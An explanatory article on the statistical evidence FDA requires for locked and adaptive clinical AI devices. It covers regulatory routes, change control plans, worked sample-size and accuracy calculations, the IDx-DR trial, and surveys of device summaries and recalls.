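# Statistical evidence that medical device regulators require for locked and adaptive clinical AI

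## What regulators approve, and when an algorithm counts as locked or adaptive

Clinical AI devices are medical products whose output depends on an algorithm, usually one trained on patient data. They may mark suspected tumours on a scan, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, or warn a specialist that someone is having a stroke. A manufacturer usually needs a regulator's permission before selling such a product. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To get permission, the manufacturer tests the software on patients whose condition doctors have already established and shows that it classifies enough of them correctly.

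A test of this kind measures the software on the day of the test, which causes little trouble if the software stays the same. But a manufacturer can retrain an algorithm every few months, let it keep learning from new patients' data, or build a device on a general-purpose language model that another company may replace at any time. How much evidence a regulator should ask for in these cases depends on exactly what is being authorised and what counts as a change to it.

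### The intended use

FDA authorises a device for an intended use, rather than an algorithm as such. The intended use covers the medical purpose, patients, users and setting for which the manufacturer seeks authorisation. For example, ContaCT is a stroke-alert program that searches CT angiograms (X-ray images of blood vessels filled with dye) for a suspected blockage in one of the brain's large arteries and notifies a specialist when it finds one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, report that ContaCT detected 87% of the blockages in its study and correctly raised no alert for 89% of the images without one, and that specialists heard about patients sooner than under ordinary care. Those results support using ContaCT as an alert, but they would be weak evidence for selling the same code to rule out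 strokes without a radiologist looking at the image.

In law, intended use means the objective intent of whoever is responsible for the product's labelling, and FDA can infer it from the product's design and distribution as well as its label. The intended use of generative AI, which composes new text or images, can therefore be hard to determine. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, includes the example of a product meant to summarise a consultation. If the software makes up a diagnosis that nobody raised, it has gone from summarising to diagnosing, regardless of its label.

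The same briefing explains why regulators do not authorise foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. One such model could underlie both a device that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. Those are two devices with different intended uses, so each needs its own evidence. FDA kept to this position in 2026, writing that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted by the consultancy Innolitics in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

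### Three routes to the US market

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines its route to market. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale. There are three review routes for the rest.

510(k) clearance is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have a predicate, a comparable device already legally on the market. The manufacturer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate. Roughly, this means that the two have the same intended use, and that any difference in technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and leaves the new device at least as safe and effective. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) makes clear that the predicate need not contain AI. Because the standard is a comparison, how demanding it is depends partly on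 the predicate.

De Novo classification is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no predicate. FDA must find that general controls, which apply to all devices, provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, either alone or with special controls for that type of device. Special controls can include particular performance tests or labelling. Current federal regulations require a manufacturer that proposes special controls to explain how they provide that assurance. A device authorised through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later devices.

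Premarket approval (PMA) is for high-risk devices. The standard is again reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but the manufacturer must establish it for its own device without relying on a predicate.

Section 860.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines the legal term "reasonable assurance" in words rather than numbers. A device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. It is effective if it will give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population. The evidence must be valid scientific evidence, which ranges from well-controlled investigations down to well-documented case histories and excludes isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinion.

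No US statute sets a general accuracy figure for diagnostic devices, and one would be hard to set because a missed stroke and an unnecessary skin biopsy do very different amounts of harm. FDA decides what evidence it needs case by case. Under § 360c of the U.S. Code (2010), a manufacturer can meet with FDA to present a plan for demonstrating effectiveness, and within 30 days of the meeting the agency must specify in writing the type of evidence that would suffice. Numerical thresholds come from these agreements, special controls, or comparison with a predicate device.

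Under § 860.7, a well-controlled investigation must also use a test device that is standardised in its "composition or design and performance". An algorithm that changes during the study, or soon after it, fits that requirement poorly.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The usual definitions come from FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. A look-up table is locked, and so is a complex image classifier with fixed parameters. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour after authorisation, so the same scan may produce one output in March and another in June.

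FDA uses "adaptive" a little more narrowly than this. Its digital health glossary, which FDA describes as educational and not as policy, gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for a model with a defined process for continual learning. But it makes sense to count planned updates by the manufacturer as adaptation too, because they also change a device's behaviour after authorisation and raise many of the same statistical problems.

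A manufacturer can update an algorithm by releasing discrete retrained versions. For example, it might retrain a stroke detector once a year on new scans, test the result and release it. Every hospital runs a fixed function between releases, so each version is a locked algorithm that a conventional study can measure. However, the risk of accepting at least one bad update grows with the number of updates.

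In automatic learning, the software changes itself during use, with no person deciding on each change. The 2019 paper divides the process into learning, when the algorithm works out from new cases how to change its behaviour, and updating, when the new version goes into use. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers both this "continuous learning" and changes that need human review or action. A study of one version may not describe a later one, even if the two are only days apart, and if the software adapts to local patients, two hospitals that bought the same product may soon have different versions. As of November 2024, FDA had not authorised any AI device with an unlocked model.

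A model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can stay the same while the rest of the system changes. An older example is a manufacturer making its software compatible with another company's CT scanners. A system built on a language model has many more parts that can change: the prompt, the settings, the documents it retrieves, the guardrails, the tools and the interface. Together with the model version, these make up the deployed configuration, the whole system that the user encounters. Feng and colleagues define a model similarly broadly, as the entire pipeline that produces the output, including feature extraction, pre-processing and the handling of missing data. By that definition, a new pre-processing step creates a new model even if the weights are unchanged.

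The device manufacturer may not control all of these parts. The developer of a foundation model decides whether to supply it locked or unlocked, and may disclose little about its training. FDA has long held that device manufacturers that use bought-in software are still responsible for safety and performance.

Language models with frozen weights may also fall short of FDA's definition of "locked", which requires that an algorithm give the same output for the same input and not change with use. Such a model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it commonly picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same patient record can therefore diverge at an early word and end in different advice, so the system meets only the second condition. Developers can turn off the random choice, although small numerical differences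 between runs may still alter an output. A tester therefore can't simply score each patient as a hit or a miss, because the device may catch the same stroke on nine runs out of ten.

Whether a change legally requires a new submission does not depend on any of these labels. A cleared device needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. A device with premarket approval needs a new submission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. In principle, a reworded prompt could meet either test, and a full retraining might meet neither.

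### The governing US documents

The 2022 statute is the only binding law among the documents that FDA and Congress have written specifically about changing algorithms or the plans that permit changes.

- April 2019: FDA's discussion paper on modifications to AI software. It proposed the idea of authorising future changes in advance. FDA stated that it was not even draft guidance and that the full approach might need new powers from Congress.
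- 29 December 2022: section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified as § 360e–4 of the U.S. Code. FDA may approve or clear a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes that the manufacturer may make without a new submission if they pass set tests. The device must be safe and effective without any of the changes. A competitor may use only the version that preceded the planned changes as a predicate.
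- December 2024, reissued August 2025: final guidance on writing PCCPs for AI devices. The notice announcing it, from FDA, states that it is "not binding on FDA or the public", and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the reissue to 18 August. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to all three routes, whereas section 515C mentions only approved and cleared devices.
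- January 2025: draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. FDA still marked it "Draft" and "Not for implementation" in July 2026. The agency's device centre had put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority half of its publication plans, in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.
- August 2026: FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and sets no policy, including on what evidence a submission should contain.

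The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), dates the first PCCPs to 2020, before Congress had legislated for them. The firm expects that formal policy on generative AI could take months or years, so individual authorisations may again show what FDA accepts before it issues guidance.

### The statistics, on ten patients

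Suppose a stroke detector gives each brain scan a score from 0 to 100 and sends an alert at 50 or above. The table shows ten invented patients. The second column gives the reference standard, which is the best available determination of the truth. Here it might be the agreed reading of several neuroradiologists.

| Patient | Blocked artery? | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 92 | Yes |
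| B | Yes | 81 | Yes |
| C | Yes | 74 | Yes |
| D | Yes | 58 | Yes |
| E | Yes | 35 | No |
| F | No | 66 | Yes |
| G | No | 41 | No |
| H | No | 27 | No |
| I | No | 18 | No |
| J | No | 9 | No |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the device flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag. Both are 80% in the table. Feng and colleagues call these the most common endpoints for a yes-or-no classifier, because they tend not to depend on how common the disease is. The share of alerts that are correct does depend on it. That share is also 80% in the table, but among 1,000 patients of whom only ten have a blockage, the same device would send about eight correct alerts and 198 false ones.

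Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch patient E and raise sensitivity to 100%, but patient G would get a false alert and specificity would drop to 60%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this trade-off over every possible threshold. It equals the proportion of sick–healthy pairs in which the sick patient has the higher score. The device ranks 22 of the 25 pairs here correctly, so its AUC is 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But a clinic uses the device at one threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee that the manufacturer chose a good one.

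Five sick patients provide very little evidence. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated studies, captures the true value at least 95% of the time. The interval runs from 28% to 99% for a result of four out of five, but narrows to between 71% and 87% for 80 out of 100.

Suppose the manufacturer must meet a performance goal (a threshold fixed before the study) of 70% sensitivity, and the whole confidence interval must lie above it. With five sick patients, no device can pass, because even five correct alerts give an interval that reaches down to 48%. With 100 sick patients, the device needs at least 80 correct alerts. A type I error is accepting a device whose real sensitivity is not above 70%. If the real sensitivity is exactly 70%, the device will still reach 80 or more correct alerts by chance about 1.6% of the time. Power is the chance of accepting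 a device whose real sensitivity is above 70%. It is about 93% if the real sensitivity is 85%, but only about 56% if it is 80%, so a manufacturer whose device is only modestly better than the goal would want a larger study.

Manufacturers need to compare an update with the existing version, often using a non-inferiority test to show that the new version is not meaningfully worse. The manufacturer fixes a non-inferiority margin in advance, such as a loss of five percentage points in sensitivity, and the confidence interval for the difference must exclude any larger loss. Suppose both versions have a sensitivity of 80%, each measured on its own group of 100 sick patients. The measured difference is zero, but the interval extends about 11 points either way, so the update fails. With 1,000 sick patients in each group, the interval extends only about 3.5 points either way, and the update passes.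 Running both versions on the same patients usually makes the comparison more precise. Setting the margin is a matter of judgment, and a margin of five points means accepting up to five more missed blockages in every 100 patients who have one.

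## Testing a fixed algorithm: endpoint, threshold and sample size

Before the main study of a locked algorithm begins, the manufacturer has to decide what it is claiming, how to establish which patients have the condition, what to measure, what to compare the device with, what result counts as a pass, how many patients to enrol and how to analyse the data. FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends writing these decisions down before the study starts, even when it uses existing scans, because someone who has already seen the results can often find a cut-off or an exclusion that makes the device look better than it is.

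IDx-DR is a good example because both its trial and FDA's reasoning are public. The software detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. FDA authorised it in April 2018 through the De Novo route, and it was the first AI device in any field of medicine that FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

### The claim, the reference standard and the endpoint

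The manufacturer, IDx, claimed that primary care staff could use its software to find "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a study designed to test that claim. In ten primary care practices, staff who had never photographed an eye before operated the camera after four hours of training. A study with professional photographers would have supported a narrower claim.

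For the reference standard, certified photographers took a second, wider set of stereoscopic photographs of each patient. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. Patients also had an OCT scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. The scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but the readers had recognised it from the photographs in only six. The software's sensitivity was 87.2% when the reference standard used the photographs alone and 85.9% when it also used the scans.

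Some reference standards are available for only some patients. Doctors biopsy suspicious findings on a mammogram but seldom biopsy a breast that looks healthy, so a study limited to biopsied women would leave out many cancers that everyone missed. When the reference standard depends on clinicians' opinions, FDA wants to know how many clinicians took part, how qualified they were and how often they disagreed.

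The main endpoints for IDx-DR were sensitivity and specificity, calculated per patient from the worse eye. Other kinds of output need different measures. A risk score should be calibrated, so that about 5% of patients given a 5% risk develop the disease. For software that marks suspicious spots, false marks per scan matter too. None of these endpoints shows that patients do better. The IDx-DR trial did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight, and FDA based its case for a benefit on the value of treating retinopathy early.

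### Four study designs

Four designs cover most first authorisations. They can overlap, because a test on stored scans still needs either a goal or a comparator.

A study against a performance goal suits a device with no close equivalent, or one whose equivalent the manufacturer cannot run on the same patients. IDx-DR had such a study. A more recent example is Innolitics' *Allix5*, a program that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from her mammogram, which FDA authorised in May 2025. Its AUC had to exceed 0.64 and was 0.70 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.72) on 77,511 examinations from 44,112 patients. The design is simple, but its value depends on whether the goal is sensible, and an AUC of 0.64 represents modest discrimination.

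If there is an earlier device to compare with, the manufacturer can run a non-inferiority study, which fits the 510(k) route well. In its draft guidance, FDA calls testing both devices on the same patients "key", since one group of patients may be harder to diagnose than another. Using the same patients also greatly reduces the number needed. Suppose two devices each have a sensitivity of 80%, the margin is five points and the manufacturer wants 90% power. With separate groups, it would need about 1,345 diseased patients for each device. If both devices read the same images and disagreed on 10% of the diseased patients, about 420 in total would be enough.

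Standalone testing measures the software's output with no clinician involved. Manufacturers often use stored cases, which are quick to collect and can include many examples of rare disease. They can also use stored cases to answer narrow questions. Innolitics describes one study of 2,425 cases that tested whether the breast imaging software Saige-Dx had a non-inferior AUC on images from Siemens machines compared with images from other makers' machines.

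Stored cases can make a device look better than it is. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinical trial. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons. In the laboratory study, the experts who set the reference standard saw only the images that the software saw, so they could miss the same disease that it missed. In the trial, novices took the pictures, and enrolling patients prospectively left less room for selecting convenient cases.

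Standalone accuracy is most informative for an autonomous device. When a clinician makes the final decision, the device may find many tumours and still not help, because the clinician already sees them or ignores its marks. The fourth design, the multi-reader multi-case study, tests clinicians with and without the device.

### How a reader study works

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is final guidance on studies of software that directs radiologists' attention to possible abnormalities. For several types of this software, including some used on mammograms and chest X-rays, a federal regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the device improves readers' performance.

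In a "fully crossed" study, every reader interprets every case with and without the software. If the software is meant to be on screen throughout, readers interpret half of the cases unaided in the first session and aided in the second, and the other half in the reverse order. FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the images. For each case, a reader might first decide whether to call the patient back and then rate how suspicious the scan looks. The decisions are used to calculate sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings are used to calculate an AUC. FDA generally recommends including the AUC in the primary analysis.

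Software meant only as a second look allows a quicker study design, in which the reader records an opinion, sees the software's marks and then records a second opinion. But a reader who knows that help is coming may be less careful the first time. One remedy FDA suggests is to end the review of a random share of cases after the unaided reading, and to tell the reader which ones only once that reading is finished.

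Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* summarises a study of a recently cleared program that finds nodules on chest CT scans. Fifteen radiologists read 300 scans, 100 with nodules and 200 without. Their average AUC rose from 0.768 without the software to 0.835 with it. A stricter measure, which also required them to locate the nodules correctly, rose from 0.723 to 0.800. If the software had no effect, differences this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. On its own, the software had a sensitivity of 78.3% (95% interval 71.0–84.8%) and made 0.76 false marks per scan (0.64–0.90).

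If every radiologist read every scan, there were 4,500 readings in each condition, but they are not independent. Many readers tend to miss the same faint nodule, and a weak reader makes mistakes on many scans. The analysis has to account for both effects, or the confidence interval will be much too narrow. Adding scans does little to compensate for having only a few readers.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a hospital. The investigators chose a mix in which one scan in three had a nodule, and FDA warns that readers may change their behaviour when disease is more common than they are used to. Readers also know that no patient's treatment depends on their answer. The gain also depends on the cases. In a study of RevealAI-Lung, which assesses whether a nodule is malignant, Innolitics reports that average AUC rose from 0.538 unaided to 0.719 with the software.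 The unaided figure is close to chance, which suggests that the cases were unusually hard, so the gain on everyday ones might be smaller. A randomised trial in real clinics would avoid many of these problems, but FDA accepts that it may be impractical for rare diseases.

### From the threshold to the sample size

A performance goal should have a clinical justification, such as earlier studies of how well doctors do the same task. For retinopathy, Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. But they also write that the goals for IDx-DR reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers" as well as regulatory requirements, so the number of patients the company expected to recruit influenced the goals. Goals can differ between devices of the same type. Innolitics lists goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity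 for AEYE-DS, a retinopathy test that FDA cleared in 2022.

Suppose that a manufacturer wants to show that sensitivity is above 75%, and believes that it is really 85%. The null hypothesis, which the study tries to rule out, is that sensitivity is 75% or lower. The usual approximate formula for the number of diseased patients is:

n = [ z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the performance goal (0.75) and p₁ is the expected value (0.85). From the normal distribution, z₁ is 1.96 for a one-sided type I error of 2.5% and z₂ is 1.282 for 90% power. The terms in the bracket are 0.849 and 0.458, which add up to 1.306. Dividing by 0.10 and squaring gives 170.6, so the study needs 171 diseased patients.

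The ten-point gap between 75% and 85% must allow for chance error in both directions. With 171 patients, the measured sensitivity must be about 6.5 points above 75% to make chance an implausible explanation. A device whose real sensitivity is 85% will score more than 3.5 points below that only about one time in ten. Both calculations give a pass mark of about 81.5%, or at least 140 correct results out of 171.

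If 20% of the people enrolled have the disease, finding 171 such patients means enrolling about 855 people. A sensible plan would add some more, since about half of all studies that size would find fewer than 171. The requirement also changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Real sensitivity (goal 75%) | Diseased patients | People enrolled at 20% prevalence | People enrolled at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
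| 90% | 68 | 340 | 3,400 |
| 85% | 171 | 855 | 8,550 |
| 80% | 742 | 3,710 | 37,100 |

The last column shows why manufacturers so often use stored cases or enrichment, which means deliberately recruiting people more likely to have the disease. IDx began enrichment partway through its trial by seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar. About 32% of these patients had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 19% of the others.

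Enrichment raises the share of positive results that are correct. In the IDx-DR trial this share was 73%, but it would have been roughly 67% at the 19% prevalence among patients enrolled without enrichment. Enrichment can also change sensitivity and specificity if it brings in more severe cases or healthy patients who are harder to classify.

### What the IDx-DR trial showed

The trial enrolled 900 people from January to July 2017. Of these, 892 completed all the procedures and 819 had both a reference grading and a result from the software. The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The main analysis used a statistical model, which also corrected specificity for the enrichment, so its figures differ slightly:

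| | Null hypothesis (performance goal) | Expected value, used for planning | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The expected values, 85% and 82.5%, are easy to mistake for the goals. Abràmoff and colleagues give the null hypotheses in their methods section, but in their abstract and results table they label the expected values "superiority endpoints". FDA calls them "performance thresholds" in its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces.

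The difference matters for sensitivity but not for specificity, which the trial showed was above both thresholds. The trial showed that sensitivity was above 75% but not that it was above 85%, because the interval reaches down to 81.8%. To show sensitivity above 85%, the software would have needed about 179 correct results out of 198, six more than it had. The measured 87.2% is higher than 85%, but FDA's draft guidance says that relying on the measured figure alone is generally not acceptable in a primary analysis.

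The planned sample was 149 patients with the disease and 682 without. The formula above gives exactly those numbers at 85% power for sensitivity and 90% for specificity. The software had to pass on both measures, so even if its true sensitivity and specificity had equalled the expected values, its chance of passing the trial would have been only about three in four (0.85 × 0.90).

IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the software and the results until the data were final. The regulation that FDA created for this type of device describes it as containing "an adaptive algorithm", although the version in the trial could not change.

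Because the trial used one set of results per patient, FDA also reviewed a small study of the software's consistency. Operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, using two cameras. The software gave the same answer every time for 23 patients, and for the other patient one of the ten answers differed. Locked software can give different answers for the same eye because each new photograph is a new input.

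### Independent data and missing results

An algorithm can score well by learning quirks of its training data. FDA gives the example of a set of skin photographs in which the melanomas tend to have a ruler beside them. An algorithm that learns to look for rulers will also score well on other photographs from the same clinic. FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and that developers have no access to the test data. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers can use foreign data, but they must explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States.

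Test data also lose their independence when they are reused. If a company tests, adjusts the algorithm and tests again on the same cases, it gradually fits the algorithm to those cases. FDA discourages this in its reader-study guidance. If a company does it anyway, the agency recommends drawing cases at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each one is used, logging every access and giving developers only summary results. FDA does sometimes accept reused data. Innolitics reports that IDx-DR version 2.3, which FDA cleared in 2022, had a sensitivity of 87.7% in a study that used data from the original trial. That trial's results had been public for years, so this is weaker evidence than the same figure from new patients.

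Missing results can also distort measured accuracy. Many devices reject poor images, and FDA points out that these may be the difficult ones. If two devices use the same diagnostic model, the one that rejects more images may appear more accurate. The draft guidance recommends reporting how many cases the software rejected and recalculating performance as if the software had got all of them wrong.

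In the IDx-DR trial, the main analysis left out 73 of the 892 patients who completed the procedures. Forty had no reference grading. In a worst-case analysis, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about every one of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, which is still slightly above the 75% goal.

The other 33 had a grading but no result from the software, because their images were not good enough. Ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. Counting those ten as misses would give a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83%. However, under the labelling, clinics should retest or refer anyone who gets no result. If all 33 went to a specialist, counting them as positive would be fairer, and would raise sensitivity to 88% and lower specificity to 86%. A study plan should specify in advance which count is right for the intended use.

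The analysis must also allow for patients who contribute more than one result, as many did in the Allix5 study. Mammograms of the same woman are usually more alike than mammograms of different women, so treating one woman's mammograms as independent makes the interval too narrow.

### Why subgroup results are usually imprecise

A good overall result can hide a bad one in a particular group of patients. FDA asks for results broken down by factors including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment. But unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group, FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients and does not expect the study to be large enough to prove anything about that group.

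Those numbers are often small. IDx-DR detected 16 of the 19 patients whose OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. That is 84.2%, close to the overall figure, but the interval runs from 60.4% to 96.6%, so the software might miss anywhere from about one in 30 such patients to two in five.

Sensitivity is estimated only from patients who have the disease, so even a large subgroup may give an imprecise estimate. The main analysis included 231 Black patients. If they had retinopathy at the same rate as everyone else, about 56 of them had it, which would give a confidence interval of roughly nine percentage points either way. The analysis also included 12 Asian patients, of whom perhaps three had retinopathy. Even if the software had detected all three cases, the lower end of the interval would have been 29%.

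Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race, sex, age or study site on sensitivity. This is some evidence against very large differences, but it does not show that the software works equally well for everyone. To have a 90% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 85% in one group to 75% in another, a study would need about 335 diseased patients in each group, and the whole trial had only 198. Testing many subgroups also makes it likely that some differences will look significant by chance. The trial found higher specificity in people over 65 (p = 0.03). The investigators suggest a plausible cause, that reflections in younger people's retinas resemble signs of disease, but chance could easily produce such a result among this many comparisons.

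Measuring a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points takes roughly 196 patients with the disease. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients and a fifth of the group has the disease, an ordinary study would have to enrol about 9,800 people to include that many diseased patients from the group. Manufacturers can recruit more heavily from small groups or add stored cases, but many will report a wide confidence interval and leave the group's sensitivity uncertain until the device is in use.

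## What evidence authorised devices have reported

IDx-DR had a prospective trial with published results, but it came to market through a De Novo grant, which few AI devices receive. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, used submission numbers to classify every entry on FDA's public list of AI devices by regulatory route. Of the 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, which do not always require a clinical study. Another 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. Some entries are new versions of the same product, and Alshahrani estimates that the list covers about 1,195 distinct devices.

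The 40 De Novo grants have had influence beyond the devices they authorised. Twenty-two of them created device types under which FDA later cleared 181 more products, and any special controls that FDA sets for the first device of a type also apply to later ones.

### What the public summaries contain

FDA usually posts a summary of the evidence for each device. For a 510(k), the manufacturer writes this summary. Several research teams have reviewed large numbers of these summaries, including those behind *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) and *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). The table gives their counts as shares of all the devices they examined. Some published percentages are higher because they exclude devices with no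 reported study.

| Information in the summary | Lin and colleagues: 691 devices, 1995 to July 2023 | Windecker and colleagues: 903 devices, to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of study | 368 (53%) | not counted separately |
| Whether data were retrospective or prospective | 305 (44%) | 246 (27%) |
| Some prospective data | 53 (8%) | 53 (6%) |
| Randomised trial | 6 (0.9%) | 12 (1.3%) |
| Sample size | 323 (47%) | no total given |
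| Number of sites | 127 (18%) | no total given |
| Results by sex | 49 (7%) | 145 (16%) |
| Results by age | 37 (5%) | 117 (13%) |
| Results by race or ethnicity | 17 (2%) | not counted |

The median sample size was 300 where Lin and colleagues could find one, and the median number of sites was four. If a fifth of 300 patients have the disease, sensitivity is calculated from only 60 people, too few for a precise estimate, although an enriched sample would include more people with the disease.

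The two teams must have read mostly the same documents, yet Windecker and colleagues found fewer summaries that gave the timing of data collection, although they looked at 212 more devices. They also found about three times as many with information by sex. Differences in coding probably explain most of this, so I would not rely on any single percentage. Both teams found that prospective data were uncommon and randomised trials very rare.

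*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) is a newer survey covering summaries from 2021 to 2025. It found validation across several sites, cohorts, machines or outside datasets in 33.5% of the 519 summaries it analysed, and subgroup results or other evidence on fairness in 25.0%. The analysis excluded 586 of the original 1,105 summaries because they contained no evidence relevant to its criteria. Including them would lower the shares to about 16% and 12%.

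Reporting on subgroups seems to be improving. Salih and colleagues found evidence on fairness in 12.8% of the 2021 summaries they analysed and 33.5% of those from 2025, although their overall measure of transparency did not improve. Lin and colleagues found results broken down by demographic or similar groups for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of later ones. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that, among 168 devices FDA authorised in 2024, 43.5% of summaries gave the sex of the people studied and 15.5% gave race or ethnicity. This is a less demanding standard, because a summary can describe who took part without reporting how well the device worked for each group.

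Evidence that patients do better is much scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every device authorised up to 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial, and 12 of these had posted results. Three had a main endpoint such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

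These counts are probably too low, because the team found trials mainly through links on FDA's own summary pages. It found peer-reviewed papers for only 12 devices. Lin and colleagues searched by product and company name and found papers for 272 of their 691 devices. But Lin and colleagues also found patient outcomes in only three summaries, so the search method alone is unlikely to explain the shortage of evidence.

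### Missing evidence and unpublished evidence

A study missing from a summary may never have been done, or it may have been submitted to FDA but not made public. FDA warns on the page that hosts the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the summaries "do not include most of the information that may be submitted".

Windecker and colleagues distinguished more clearly than most between devices that had no clinical study and devices whose summaries did not mention one. Of their 903 devices, 505 (56%) had a reported clinical performance study, though for 259 of these the summary did not give the design. For 218 devices (24%), the manufacturer stated that there had been no such study, but some of these may have been tested on stored patient scans in work that the manufacturer classed as non-clinical. The other 180 summaries (20%) did not say whether there had been a clinical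 study.

The likely explanation also depends on what is missing. When a summary describes a diagnostic study but omits its sample size, FDA very probably had the number, because a reviewer could hardly assess the study without it. But when the surveys found no randomised trial, in most cases there probably was none, because investigators normally register such trials and companies have good reason to publicise good results.

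In a letter of April 2026, FDA described all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided radiology software. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency had put every one of them on hold during review, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the manufacturer's performance testing or its results. Many of these manufacturers already had a similar product on the market. FDA therefore examined the performance evidence for this type of device closely enough to object to it, which a reader of the final summaries would not normally learn. One product code is weak evidence about the rest of the list, which includes many scanners with a built-in AI function.

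*Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that critics often infer weak validation from what may only be weak disclosure. AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* describes work by Diab and Lotter, who say that FDA's framework is intentionally flexible, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what evidence a given device needed.

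I think this argument is right about FDA's review, but it doesn't help a hospital much in choosing a product. As Abulibdeh and colleagues point out, clinicians cannot assess evidence they cannot see. FDA's draft guidance includes a sample 510(k) summary with a model card (a short standard description of a model and its performance), but manufacturers do not have to follow it.

### Recalls and missing validation

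Two studies have used recalls to test whether devices without clinical studies fail more often. If such devices did, that would suggest that at least some of the missing evidence mattered. In the US, a recall can be a correction, such as a software patch, or a withdrawal from the market.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recall events in total, and 43.4% of these events occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for clearance date, medical specialty and type of manufacturer.

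Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the 903 devices in the Windecker survey and found 43 recalled:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Explicitly none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
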